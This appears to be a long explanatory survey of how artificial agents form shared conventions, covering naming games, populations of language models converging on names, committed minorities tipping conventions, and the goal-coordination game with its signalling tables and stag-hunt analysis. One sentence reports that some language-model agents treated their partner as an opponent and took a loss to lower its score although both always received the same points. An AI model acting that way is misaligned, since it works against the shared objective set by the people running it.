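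Both decisions contribute to the gain. In one variant, the agents waited until they were confident before starting a new topic but chose among familiar ones at random. For small τ, they were faster than agents that always chose at random but slower than those using the full method. Waiting probably helps because it keeps the number of meanings without an agreed name small. An agent that hears about an unfamiliar meaning adds it to the ones it knows, and then has to settle on a name for it before introducing another.

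In the room with six landmarks, by contrast, choosing goals by learning progress brought no improvement, because success also depended on a partner's unseen choices. In the naming game, the speaker chooses the topic for both agents, and the hearer learns what it was even when the exchange fails. The agents therefore always work on the same topic, and they record what the other did as well as whether the exchange worked. *Active Control of Complexity Growth in Language Games*, Schueller's doctoral thesis, notes another difference between conventions and physical skills. The first people to set a convention pick one of several arbitrary options, so many competing options can arise at once.

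All these models start with a fixed set of meanings. In the Action Game (2012), agents instead learn goals and the words for them together. This makes a failed exchange harder to interpret, because the hearer may have linked the word to a different goal or may not have learned the speaker's goal. Agents that build separate collections of goals face the same problem. Two of them could agree on the word "bridge" and still use different tests for whether a bridge is finished.

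### Populations of language models

A language model starts the game with a large vocabulary and expectations about how people behave. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether groups of such models would still form their own conventions.

The experimenters used 24 copies of the same model and a list of ten letters that served as names. In each exchange, two randomly drawn agents chose a letter at the same time. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt contained an instruction to maximise the agent's own points and a record of its last five exchanges, with both choices and the score. It did not mention a population or a reward for general agreement. The experimenters shuffled the list of letters for every agent at every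 turn, so the agents could not coordinate by choosing the first one.

All four models tested reached a common name. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so within 15 rounds of play, and the older Llama 2 took longer. In further tests, Llama 3 agents also reached a common name in groups of up to 200 and when choosing from all 26 letters. However, Flint Ashery and colleagues mention that some agents treated the other player as an opponent and accepted a loss to reduce its score, even though both always received the same points.

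### Collective bias

In the minimal naming game every word is equally likely to win, but among the language models some names won much more often, partly because each model was biased toward certain names from the start. When they could pick any letter of the alphabet, Llama 3 agents overwhelmingly chose A on their first turn, and their populations always settled on A.

The more surprising cases are those in which the agents had no detectable preference at first. When the choice was between Q and M, each model picked the two letters about equally often before it had any memory:

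| Model | First choices that were M | Runs in which M won, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 |

The result for Claude could be chance, since 40 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time. The other three results are far too one-sided to be chance.

The bias arises from how the agents respond to their experience. A Llama 3.1 agent almost always repeats a name that has just worked and switches after a failure. Suppose two agents fail to match twice, switching in between, so that one has played Q and then M, and the other M and then Q. If the model treated the letters alike, each agent would return to its first letter equally often. But the agent that began with M returns to it 84.8% of the time, while the one that began with Q returns to Q only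 45.1% of the time. If these two agents now meet, they will match on M with probability 0.549 × 0.848 = 0.47 and on Q with probability 0.451 × 0.152 = 0.07. They are therefore almost seven times as likely to match on M as on Q, and they will almost always repeat the name that worked.

A small bias can decide the outcome in simple models too. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes a naming game with two names in which an agent that knows both says one of them with a fixed probability p instead of one half. In simulations of this kind by Flint Ashery and colleagues, even a slight preference led the whole population to the favoured name. The modeller has to add the bias to the simple model, whereas in a language model it can stay hidden until the agents have played a few rounds, so testing a single agent on its first choice can miss it.

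The agents in these experiments have fixed networks and only their memories change, so they do not learn in the sense of reinforcement learning. With two names and five remembered exchanges, an agent can have at most 1,365 different memories, so its whole strategy fits in a table with one probability for each. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) simulates agents that follow such tables, which earlier researchers extracted from four language models. This makes it practical to run large populations for up to 100,000 rounds and to vary who meets whom.

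### Negotiation or shared habits

Language models have read a great deal about coordination games, possibly including papers on the naming game. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argued that the results of Flint Ashery and colleagues could not be distinguished from models repeating such material. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) counters that the biases appeared at group level even when individual agents had none. The models had probably never read that M beats Q, and the biases also appeared when the names were random strings of letters and digits. The models may still have learned the general strategy, repeating what works and switching after a failure, from their training text, but the population would have to settle on a name through its own exchanges.

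Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, shows how easily an experiment can mislead on this point. He ran a naming game with 24 agents and ten names on twelve smaller, downloadable models. Ten of the twelve formed conventions. Six did so in 50 exchanges, the fewest his test could detect, while the classical minimal game took a median of 2,076. Full records survived for five of these six, and in each the first 20 exchanges all matched, so the agents seemed to have nothing to negotiate.

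But all the agents had seen the names in the same order, and they were choosing the first one. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own order, the same five models needed between 75 and 129 exchanges. They still settled on the same name, which suggests that the copies shared a preference for the name itself as well as for its place in the list. One other model now reached agreement in only two runs out of three and took at least 14 times as long. So the agents did negotiate when they no longer saw the same order, but they apparently started with a shared preference, which agents in the classical game lack.

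The result held when Bin Tareaf changed the rules to reward mismatches, which he also counts as a sign of robustness. But it may show that the agents were matching out of habit rather than responding to incentives, since they kept matching when it lost them points. Such agents would be unreliable partners for any goal whose value they had to take into account.

Copies of one model agree more easily because they have the same habits. Agents built on different models would have less of this advantage, and Flint Ashery and colleagues name mixed populations as a subject for further work.

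De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, kept the classical rules and used a language model only for the hearer's decision. Two numbers describe such a hearer: π is the probability that it accepts a word it already has, and φ the probability that it accepts one it doesn't have. The classical hearer has π = 1 and φ = 0. From a simplified model of two competing words, De Nobili and colleagues derive that the population moves towards agreement if

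3π − 2φ − 1 > 0

A hearer that never accepts unknown words therefore needs to accept known ones more than a third of the time. If it sometimes accepts unknown words, it needs to accept known ones more often than that, because each time it accepts an unknown word it drops its whole inventory for a word that may be rare.

The three models behaved very differently. At higher temperature settings, which make a model's output more random, Llama 3.1 accepted more unknown words and its populations took longer to agree. Mistral behaved much like the classical hearer at every temperature. Phi-3 rarely accepted unknown words but often rejected known ones. At the lowest temperature, its agents still held over 30 words each after 175,000 exchanges, although the paper's summary states that populations always reached consensus.

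The wording of the prompt may explain some of this. The prompt showed the hearer its list of words and asked whether to add the new one. If the word was already on the list, "no" was a sensible answer, but the experiment counted it as a failure to agree. De Nobili and colleagues acknowledge that other wordings could change both numbers, but did not test any.

### Overturning a convention

Once everyone uses the same name, no agent gains by using another, so the convention tends to persist. A committed minority, a group of agents that always use a different name, can still overturn it. Their partners repeatedly fail to coordinate with them, and some switch to the new name. If the minority is large enough, the switching spreads until the new name replaces the old one. The smallest share that achieves this is the critical mass. It is between 10% and 40% of the population in theoretical models,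 and was about 25% in laboratory experiments with people.

Flint Ashery and colleagues started with populations that all used Q or all used M and added agents committed to the other letter. They needed these numbers:

| Model | To replace M with Q | To replace Q with M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
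| Llama 2 70B | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Except with Claude, it took more agents to remove the name that the population favoured. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any outside pressure, while Llama 2 agents kept M until two thirds of the population, a majority, was committed to Q. The figures are rough because the experiments ran only three to ten times per case. For three of the models, the change also had to happen within 30 rounds, so a slower takeover by a smaller group would not have counted.

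With a wider choice of names, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found one pair of names for which 3% of the population was enough to switch the convention from one to the other, while the reverse switch took more than 63%. Bin Tareaf could estimate a critical mass for seven of his twelve models, and none of the estimates fell within the range of 21% to 25% that he takes from the human experiments. Two populations changed convention at 20%, and five needed 30% or more. Another two kept their convention against every minority he tested, up to 40%.

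The critical mass for language-model agents therefore depends on the model, the two names and the direction of change. These studies used fairly old or small models, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

### Why goals are harder than names

The naming game shows that agents can agree through their own encounters, without a central authority. But its names are interchangeable, since a match on *bako* is worth exactly as much as a match on *tiru* and neither takes more effort to say. Goals differ in both respects, because one landmark may be further away than another and one door may lead to something more useful.

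A difference in value changes which conventions are stable. Suppose a population has settled on a joint goal that gives each partner a, and another goal would give each of them b. An agent that meets partners at random gains by switching only if the share x of agents already pursuing the new goal satisfies x · b > (1 − x) · a, which means

x > a/(a + b)

If the goals are equally valuable, the share is one half. Real populations often change earlier, because agents respond to a few recent encounters rather than an exact average. If the new goal is worth three times as much, a quarter is enough, but if nobody pursues it yet, the population will stay with the worse goal. This can't happen with names, because no name is worth more than another. The calculation assumes that both partners place the same value on each goal. If they don't, they have something to bargain over.

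Failure is also a bigger setback with goals than with names. A failed attempt at a joint goal can take a whole episode and teach the agent much less than a failed exchange in the naming game, which takes one utterance and lets the hearer learn what the speaker meant.

Naming games differ most from joint goal selection in what counts as success. A naming game ends when one name has displaced all the others. If curious agents settled on one goal in the same way, they would match in every episode but never practise anything else, and they would lose interest in the goal once they had mastered it. They need to change goals often, and to do so together. They can usefully set a convention for which signal stands for which goal, since signals, like names, are interchangeable.

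## The goal-coordination game: agreeing on a goal before acting

In the naming game, agents learn a shared name for an object that the speaker can point at. An agent cannot point at a goal it has just chosen, because the outcome doesn't exist yet. The goal-coordination game, by Nisioti and colleagues, adapts the naming game to such goals. Before each training episode, one agent sends a signal and the other picks a goal in response. Both use the rewards they earn afterwards to learn what the signals mean.

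### One round of the game

Each agent keeps a table with a row for every goal and a column for every message. The messages are numbered symbols with no built-in meaning. With 21 goals and 30 messages, as in the room with six landmarks, the table has 630 cells, which all start at zero. The cell C(g, m) holds the agent's estimate of the reward it will get in an episode in which its own goal is g and the message is m. Training then goes as follows:

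1. The program makes one of the two agents the leader, at random, and the other the follower.
2. The leader draws a goal from its own distribution, which is uniform in these experiments.
3. The leader looks along the row for that goal and picks a message, favouring those with high values.
4. The follower looks down the column for that message and picks a goal, again favouring high values.
5. Both agents act, each pursuing its own goal and collecting its own reward.
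6. After a batch of episodes, each agent updates its policy and its table.

Both choices use a softmax, a formula that turns values into probabilities. A leader with goal g sends message m with probability

p(m) = exp(C(g, m)/T) / (sum over all messages k of exp(C(g, k)/T))

and the follower applies the same formula to its column. At a high temperature T, the agent chooses almost at random. At a low one, it nearly always takes the option with the highest value. Nisioti and colleagues set T to 1/30, which is low for rewards between 0 and 1.

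The update is a moving average. If r is the agent's average reward over the episodes in the batch that had goal g and message m, the new value is

C(g, m) = (1 − α) · (old value) + α · r

with α = 0.1. A small α keeps the meanings of the messages from shifting faster than the policies can adapt.

The agents never see each other's goals, rewards or tables. Each uses a single table both to lead and to follow, so what it learns about a message as a follower also affects which messages it sends as a leader. The two agents don't need to list their goals in the same order or describe them in the same way. Nisioti and colleagues therefore suggest that robots from different manufacturers could use the procedure, but they tested it only with agents that had the same list of goals.

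### A worked update

In an invented case, there are three messages and two goals, A and B, that have no landmark in common. Blue leads and draws A. Its row for A contains only zeros, so it sends each message with probability 1/3, and here it sends message 2. Pink's column for message 2 also contains only zeros, so pink picks A or B with equal probability. If pink picks A and the two succeed, and no other episode in the batch used this combination, the average reward is 1. Both agents then raise their cell for A and message 2 from 0 to 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

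At this temperature, that small change has a large effect. The cell now has weight exp(0.1 × 30) = exp(3), or about 20, while each empty cell has weight 1. The next time blue leads with goal A, it sends message 2 with probability 20/(20 + 1 + 1), or about 91%. The table shows how the probabilities grow with further successes, for this example and for the full-sized game, if all competing cells remain at zero:

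| Updates with an average reward of 1 | Value of the cell | Leader picks it from 3 messages | Leader picks it from 30 messages | Follower picks it from 2 goals | Follower picks it from 21 goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33% | 3% | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 91% | 41% | 95% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 99.3% | 91% | 99.7% | 94% |
| 3 | 0.27 | over 99.9% | 99% | over 99.9% | 99% |

The success with A makes it harder to agree on B for a while. Blue's row for B is still empty, so when blue leads with B it sends message 2 a third of the time, and pink now answers that message with A in 95% of cases. The chance that the two match on B falls from 50% to 35%. A failure earns zero, which is already the cell's value, so blue does not learn to avoid message 2. It stops using that message for B only once another one has worked.

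In the full-sized game, chance strongly influences which associations form first. A batch contains 60,000 time steps and an episode can last 500, so an early batch may have as few as 120 episodes to spread over 630 cells. Most of the cells that come up will do so only once, so a single lucky episode in one of them gives it an average reward of 1. That raises the leader's probability of repeating the message from 3% to 41%.

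Agents can also get stuck with an early association that works only moderately well. Suppose blue's goal is 100100 and pink reads the message as 100010. The goals differ, but whichever agent goes to the first landmark lets the other succeed, so each may be rewarded in some episodes. If the cell's value reaches 0.5, any single message whose cell is still at zero is exp(15), or about 3.3 million, times less likely to be sent, so the agents will almost never try a message that might have worked better. If the association stops earning any reward, its value shrinks by a tenth with every update that uses it. It takes 22 such updates to fall from 0.5 to below 0.05, where the alternatives have a realistic chance of being sent again.

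### Results

Pairs that played the game finished with an evaluation reward of 0.914 ± 0.004, nearly the same as the 0.917 of pairs that had the same goal imposed in every episode and well above the 0.828 of pairs that chose their goals independently. After 6.6 million time steps, the pairs that played the game still earned less than the pairs with imposed goals and took longer to reach their goals, but by the end they had caught up on both measures.

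Pairs with a shared goal imposed in half of their episodes earned a final reward of 0.913, nearly the same as pairs that played the game, but the latter ended up reaching their goals faster.

The experimenters assign the goals during evaluation, so these scores measure how well the agents learned to reach goals, not how well they communicate. The evidence for communication comes from training. When Nisioti and colleagues removed the individual goals, pairs playing the game reached 100% alignment and again matched the pairs with imposed goals in reward and speed. Both results held with three landmarks and with six.

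In the same experiments, going from three landmarks to six made learning about four times slower. Pairs with imposed goals slowed just as much, although they had nothing to agree on, so the extra time seems to have gone into learning to reach more goals rather than learning to agree. The experiments had at most 15 cooperative goals, a small range from which to predict how much agreement would slow learning with hundreds.

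Hamon (2025), one of the paper's authors, includes the study in his doctoral thesis, *Towards open-ended dynamics in Artificial Life and Artificial Intelligence*, with the same results. He also resolves the paper's conflicting descriptions of the smaller room, stating that the methods differed less there.

The experiments show that communication is one way to make independent goal selection compatible with cooperation. Inria concludes more broadly that it is the natural way. Two agents that worked through the same list of goals in the same fixed order would also match in every episode, without exchanging any messages. However, they would have to share the order beforehand, and the game's advantage is that its agents start with only the set of messages in common.

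### Skill and signal depend on each other

The agents learn what the messages mean at the same time as they learn to reach the goals, and each can hold the other back. Nisioti and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem. For a cooperative goal, the average reward in a cell is roughly a product,

r = a · s

where a is the chance that the partner's goal fits, given the message, and s is the chance that the agents then succeed. Suppose the partner always understands the message, but the agents can reach the goal only one time in ten. The average reward is 0.1, so one update raises the cell to just 0.01, and the leader's probability of sending that message again goes from 3.3% to 4.4%. A correct association therefore gains almost nothing while the agents lack the skill to use it. Conversely, a highly skilled pair with meaningless messages will mostly fail, and its policies will receive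 the same noisy feedback as those of agents that choose goals independently.

Nisioti and colleagues tracked alignment and reward for several goals during training. For the cooperative goals, the two rose together, and each seemed to drive the other. For the individual goal, reward reached its maximum without any alignment. Individual goals probably help the agents solve the problem, since an agent can practise them whatever its partner does, and this practice raises s for the cooperative goals too.

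The follower also needs a reason to join in. By choosing an individual goal, it can almost always earn the reward of 1/β. Joining the leader's cooperative goal pays 1 if the two succeed, so it is the better choice only if

a · s > 1/β

With β = 2, the value used in the main experiments, the follower needs a better than even chance of success. It rarely has that early in training, which may be another reason for the slow start.

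Experiments in the three-landmark room with β set to 1, 2, 4 and 8 fit this explanation. Low values slowed learning, which Nisioti and colleagues attribute to followers having too little incentive to choose cooperative goals. At β = 1, a follower earns the same reward for walking to a landmark alone as for helping the leader, and walking alone is less risky.

### Deadlock and spare messages

Two agents with 21 messages can give each of 21 goals its own message, but they have no spare messages if they make a mistake. Nisioti and colleagues compared tables with 21, 30 and 40 messages. With 21, the pairs learned more slowly, never reached full alignment and earned slightly less during training, although their final evaluation reward was about the same. With 30, these problems disappeared, and 40 brought no further benefit.

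They traced the problem to a deadlock. If the leader uses a message for one goal and the follower learns to read it as another, that message is no longer available for the association that would have worked. At least two goals then stayed misaligned until training ended.

A message can become blocked in a game with two goals and two messages. Suppose blue happens to use message 1 in its first success as leader with goal A, and pink happens to use message 2 in its own. Both agents now answer either message with A. When one leads with B, the other picks A, and both fail. No cell for B ever rises above zero, so neither agent gets a reason to answer any message with B.

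A third message would break the deadlock. The leader's row for B contains only zeros, so it sends the new message a third of the time. The follower hasn't yet learned to link that message to either goal, so it picks B half the time. They therefore match in one in six of the episodes where the leader draws B, and after one success the new association begins to grow. Spare messages let agents form new associations without first undoing what they have learned.

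### The risky follower

The agents don't always end up with the same goal, even when their messages work. In a run with β = 4, where an individual goal pays 0.25, the leader chose the goal 000001, the sixth landmark alone. The follower responded with 010001, the second and sixth landmarks together. The leader went to the sixth landmark, collected 0.25 and stopped there, so the follower only had to reach the second landmark to collect 1.

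Nisioti and colleagues call this the risky follower. The follower gives up an almost certain reward of 0.25, and gets nothing if it has misread the message or the leader fails to arrive. The same threshold of 1/β applies, so at β = 4 the risk is worth taking if the chance of success is above a quarter. The follower exploits what the leader would do anyway, but the leader loses nothing because its own goal requires no help.

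The pair can earn more this way than by always sharing a goal. In the three-landmark room, half of the goals are cooperative. With β = 4, two agents that always have the same goal can earn at most 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.625 each, or 1.25 together. Pairs that played the game exceeded this limit during training. If the follower turned all of the leader's individual goals into successful cooperative ones, the pair would average 0.5 × (0.25 + 1) + 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1.625 together.

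Higher values of β led to more reward in training but less alignment, without any loss in evaluation. Alignment is therefore a means of learning cooperative goals, and agents that maximise their own rewards will drop it when a different pair of goals earns more reward. Nisioti and colleagues note that whether this is desirable depends on the application. It is useful for a cleaning robot to find a task that complements its partner's, unless the partner expected it to lift the other end of a table.

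Nisioti and colleagues do not measure alignment entirely consistently. They define it as the share of training episodes in which both agents pursue the same *cooperative* goal. In the room with six landmarks, the leader draws an individual goal in 6 of 21 cases, so a pair would score only 71% even if the follower always copied the leader. Yet they describe a pair with 21 messages as falling short of "perfect alignment" in this room, so some of their figures must also count episodes in which both agents share an individual goal.

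### Lewis's signalling games

The goal-coordination game closely resembles the signalling games that the philosopher David Lewis described in *Convention* (1969). Lewis asked how signals could acquire meanings without an earlier language in which to agree on them. In the simplest of his games, a sender observes which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one right act, and both players are rewarded if the receiver chooses it.

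With n states, n signals and n acts, there are n! ways to give each state its own signal so that the players always reach the right act. All of them work equally well, so the players choose among them by convention. In the goal-coordination game, the leader's goal replaces the state and the follower's goal replaces the act. With 21 goals and 30 messages, two agents can choose from about 7 × 10^26 such assignments.

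Lewis's game has a similar deadlock. With two states and two signals, the receiver can always choose the act for the first state, whichever signal it receives. The sender then gains nothing by changing how it signals, and as long as the signals carry no information, the receiver gains nothing by responding to them. Neither player can improve the outcome alone, although both would do better with a working code.

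In Lewis's game, the receiver can perform the right act as soon as it knows which one is right. In the goal-coordination game, the follower may understand the message and still be unable to reach the goal. The leader and follower can also succeed separately, while Lewis's players always receive the same reward.

This second difference can make an ambiguous message less harmful. In the simplest Lewis game, a signal that stands for two states must cause some mistakes, because no act is right for both. In the goal-coordination game, if the leader uses one message for both 000001 and 010001, a follower that always answers with 010001 can succeed in either case. The agents therefore have less reason than Lewis's players to develop a separate message for each goal.

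### How much of this is negotiation

The leader fixes its goal before it sends the message and keeps that goal throughout the episode, whatever the follower chooses. The follower can't reply, so unlike most negotiators, it can't tell the leader it rejects the goal or propose another. It can only go along with the leader or pursue something else, so the leader's message works like a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

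The follower also cannot influence the leader's choice of goal over many episodes, because the leader uses the values in its table to choose a message, not a goal. If pink always refused to help with a particular door, blue might change its message for that door but would draw it just as often. Pink would lose reward by refusing and never get a better offer.

This hardly matters in the landmark room, where every shared cooperative goal is worth the same to both agents. But the experiments contain a milder conflict of interest between helping the leader and taking the safe reward for an individual goal. The tests with different values of β show that this conflict affects learning.

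Suppose the first door in the earlier example paid blue 3 and pink 1, and the second paid blue 1 and pink 3. The game would probably still bring the agents to the same door, because the follower would accept 1 over 0. If leaders picked the doors they preferred, the random choice of leader would decide which agent got 3. Whether that is better or worse than a compromise is a question for bargaining theory. The game solves the problem of mismatched goals, but nobody has shown what it does when agents rank the goals differently.

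The game also changes whose curiosity directs the learning. Only the leader draws a goal according to its own interests, while the follower chooses by expected reward. This loses nothing in these experiments, because the leaders draw goals at random. If leaders chose by learning progress instead, the follower would go along with goals it might already have mastered, as long as it expected a reward. But the game might also make learning progress more reliable, because the partner's goal would depend on the message and vary less from one episode to the next. Nisioti and colleagues tested learning progress only with agents that chose independently, so it is unknown which effect would be stronger. According to Inria, the researchers expected in their original proposal that learning progress would deal with the instability of several agents learning at once, before the need to align goals emerged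 as a separate obstacle.

Nisioti and colleagues relate alignment to shared intentionality, an idea from the psychologists Michael Tomasello and Malinda Carpenter. People who cooperate in this sense attend to the same goal and know that they are doing so. The pairs in the landmark room attend to the same goal, but this knowledge is harder to find in them, because a policy receives only its own agent's goal and a table contains only expected rewards. An agent behaves the same way whether its partner has adopted the goal or is merely heading for a useful landmark, and the risky follower depends on this.

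### Larger groups and richer goals

All the experiments used two agents and a fixed list of goals. Nisioti and colleagues suggest that a larger population could play the game if the program drew a new pair for every episode, as in the naming game. Each agent would then have to learn messages that work with every partner.

It would also need a different way to divide the work. With three agents and only two complementary habits, such as taking the leftmost or the rightmost landmark, at least two agents must share a habit, and they will head for the same landmark whenever they are paired. Nisioti and colleagues expect specialisation to stop being the best strategy in larger groups, and they propose giving the policy a memory and adding the message to its input. A simple way to use the message stage would be to have the leader take the leftmost landmark, but the policy doesn't currently receive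 its agent's role as input.

Pairing agents at random may be enough to give a population a shared code, but research on related games suggests that it would not necessarily make the code any better. In *referential games*, which descend from Lewis's model, a sender describes an object and a receiver has to pick it out. *Revisiting populations in multiagent communication* (2023) notes that several earlier studies found only marginal benefits from training agents in populations, unless the experimenters added explicit pressure towards diversity or had agents imitate one another. It therefore questions the usual way of training such populations.

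The tables would also scale poorly to richer goals. Inria describes the landmark goals as compositional, meaning built from parts, but the tables don't use this. Each goal has its own row, so finding a message for 100100 doesn't help with 100010, even though the two goals share a landmark. Twelve landmarks would give 78 goals and, with the same proportion of spare messages, a table of about 8,700 cells. A thousand goals would need about 1.4 million cells. An agent that keeps inventing goals, as agents that use language models do, would have to add rows during training, and its partner might not have a corresponding goal to respond with.

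Nisioti and colleagues suggest replacing the table with a learned function that could handle continuous goals and messages, and eventually letting both emerge during training. Hamon would like agents to keep communicating during the episode, through continuous signals or drawings that could carry strategies as well as goals. Other work from the same project has explored parts of this. In the Architect-Builder Problem (2022), which Inria summarises, one agent knows the goal but cannot act, and the other can act but doesn't know the goal. They develop signals that the first uses to guide the second step by step, and these signals also work on tasks not seen in training. But only one agent starts with a goal, so the two don't have to reconcile different goals.

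According to Inria's final account of the project, which covers work up to 2025, extending the goal-coordination game to larger populations and more expressive sets of goals is still an open problem.

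## Goals that no agent can reach alone

Signalling helps agents pick the same goal from a list that both already have. In the landmark room, the experimenters wrote that list, including all 15 cooperative goals. Agents that build their own collections of goals must first discover that some goals require two agents. They can't learn this by practising alone, because an agent that attempts such a goal by itself always fails, just as it would with an impossible goal. Its learning progress is therefore zero, so it will rarely try again.

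### What makes a partner necessary

Many tasks go faster with two agents but can be done by one. Bornemann, Nisioti and colleagues (2023) built tasks of this kind, as well as tasks that require two agents, in *Emergence of Collective Open-Ended Exploration from Decentralized Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. In one task, two agents had to activate two landmarks at the edges of a map. During training, the second activation had to come within 300 steps of the first, which could leave a single agent time to walk between them. In the test version, the limit was ten steps, and each agent could activate only one of the landmarks.

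If walking between the two landmarks takes longer than the time allowed between activations, one agent cannot activate both in time and needs a partner. A short limit also makes a first success by chance much less likely. Suppose each agent activates its landmark once, at a random moment in a 1,000-step episode. The two activations will fall within 300 steps of each other about 51% of the time, but within ten steps only about 2% of the time.

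A goal can require a second agent for several reasons, and each would disappear under different conditions:

| Why one agent is not enough | Example | What would let one agent succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Actions have to coincide | A machine works only while someone keeps pressing a plate elsewhere | A plate that stays down |
| Abilities are divided | One agent can turn an object into a lemon, but only the other can eat it | Both abilities in one agent |
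| Information is divided | One agent knows the goal, but only the other can act | Telling the acting agent the goal |
| The chain of steps is too long | Several objects have to be made in sequence before time runs out | More time or more skill |

One agent could finish a long chain given enough time, so whether it requires cooperation depends on the deadline and on what the agent can currently do. A chain can therefore stop being a cooperative goal as the agent improves.

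Whether a goal requires several agents also depends on what counts as one agent. Nimonkar and colleagues divided a simulated four-legged robot among four agents, one for each leg. No single leg can walk the robot to a target, but one program that controls all four legs can. In their tests, the single program kept the robot at the target for an average of 235 steps out of 1,000, and the four agents kept it there for an average of 271.

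### The stag hunt

Even when a cooperative goal is within reach, an agent may do better by ignoring it. Nisioti and colleagues cite the philosopher Brian Skyrms for the idea that cooperation often pays more, as when hunters catch a large animal instead of a small one. In the game known as the stag hunt, two hunters choose separately between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone. With the rewards of the landmark room, where an individual goal pays 1/β of a cooperative one, the payoffs are as follows, with the agent's own reward first:

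| | Partner hunts the stag | Partner hunts a hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts the stag** | 1, 1 | 0, 1/β |
| **Agent hunts a hare** | 1/β, 0 | 1/β, 1/β |

If β is greater than 1, the game has two stable outcomes, one where both hunt the stag and one where both hunt hares. In either case, neither hunter gains by switching alone, and one who switches from hares to the stag catches nothing. Both prefer hunting the stag together, so their interests don't conflict, but each needs enough confidence that the other will hunt it too.

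Let q be the probability that the partner joins. Hunting the stag pays q · 1 + (1 − q) · 0 = q on average, and hunting hares pays 1/β for certain. The stag is therefore the better choice if

q > 1/β

The follower in the goal-coordination game faced the same threshold, which is one half at β = 2. A partner choosing at random from the 21 goals will pick exactly the same one with probability 1/21, or 4.8%.

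Counting all 3 of the partner's goals that fully fit raises q to 14%. If the partner also heads for the shared landmark in half of the 8 cases of partial overlap, and the agent always covers the other landmark, q reaches (3 + 4)/21, or 33%. That is still below one half, and the reward for cooperative goals would have to be more than three times the reward for individual ones to make them worth choosing.

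An agent that chose its goals by expected reward would therefore abandon cooperative goals if its partner chose at random. If the partner reasoned the same way, both would end up hunting hares, and neither would see evidence that the stag was worth hunting. The independent agents in the landmark room avoided this only because they drew their goals at random and could not drop the ones that earned little reward.

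Two changes to the game make cooperation even harder. If a failed hunt carries a penalty c, such as lost energy, the threshold rises to (1/β + c)/(1 + c), which is 58% for β = 2 and c = 0.2. Without this penalty, if the hunt needs three partners who decide independently, each must join with a probability of at least 79%, since 0.79 cubed is about one half.

Curiosity can have the opposite effect. If an agent gives itself an extra reward e for attempting the stag, the condition becomes q + e > 1/β. With β = 2 and q = 1/21, e has to exceed 0.45, nearly the value of a hare. But the agent only needs the extra reward until its partner joins often enough that q alone exceeds 1/β.

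### Practising on tasks that one agent can solve

Agents may also learn how to cooperate on tasks that don't require it, where the first success doesn't depend on a partner. Bornemann and colleagues trained two agents this way. Each had its own recurrent network, with no shared parameters, and learned with PPO from its own experience. The agents couldn't send each other messages.

At the start of each episode, the program built a chain of three subtasks, which the paper calls a task tree. For example, the agents might have to combine two objects and then take the result to a machine that turned it into something else. The agents did not know in advance which subtasks they faced, and they could not infer an object's use from its colour or shape. They had 1,000 steps to work these things out by experiment. Over 750,000 episodes, the networks learned a general way of exploring unfamiliar tasks,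 a process known as meta-learning.

Both agents received the same reward whichever of them finished a subtask, so an idle agent could be rewarded for whatever it happened to be doing, and one agent often became much more skilled than the other. Bornemann and colleagues therefore had the agents spend half of their episodes alone in separate environments. The difference in skill shrank, and the pairs did much better together, solving over 70% of the training task trees. Pairs that had always trained together failed at the third subtask in most episodes, mainly because they ran out of time.

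The experimenters then replaced two of the five types of subtask with versions that needed both agents. The pairs still performed well, although nothing in training had forced them to cooperate. They did slightly better than pairs trained only with the two-agent versions. Bornemann and colleagues suggest that those versions were too difficult to learn without easier tasks first. This is consistent with the low odds of hitting a ten-step window by accident.

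In a harder task, one agent has to keep pressing a plate while the other takes an object to a machine. The agents had never seen this task and solved it in 45% of trials. Videos show that both agents often got stuck in a loop of pressing the plate, walking away and hurrying back when it switched off. They succeeded when one broke out and went exploring. Bornemann and colleagues attribute this to the habit of splitting up, which had saved time in training. The agents had no way to agree on who should stay, so a trial could fail simply because neither left.

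The pairs also handled task trees of six stages, twice the depth they had trained on, but they had 4,000 steps for these, which doubled the time for each stage. One agent can carry out every stage of these trees, so the result shows how well the agents explore rather than whether they can reach goals that need two agents.

When the experimenters set all rewards to zero in the six-stage test, the agents did better on the later stages than they did with rewards. Bornemann and colleagues interpret this as a sign that an intrinsic motivation to explore had emerged. A simpler explanation is that the larger rewards for stages four to six may have disrupted the networks, which take the latest reward as an input and had never received rewards that large before. The agents in this study didn't choose their goals either, because the designers supplied the tasks and the rewards.

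### One outcome for the whole team

A team can also reach its first joint success without practising on easier tasks. In the simulated battles of Nimonkar and colleagues, a team has to work towards reducing the enemy's health to zero before it has ever won.

Their method learns two functions. One, φ, turns an agent's observation and action into a point in an abstract space. The other, ψ, turns an outcome for the whole team into a point in the same space. An action's score for a goal g is higher the closer the two points are:

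f(o, a, g) = −‖φ(o, a) − ψ(g)‖

Training moves each observation and action closer to outcomes the team reached later in the same episode, and further from random outcomes. With ideal training, exp(f) becomes proportional to the chance that the team will reach g after the agent takes that action, with later arrivals counting for less. Each agent then favours actions with a high score for the commanded goal.

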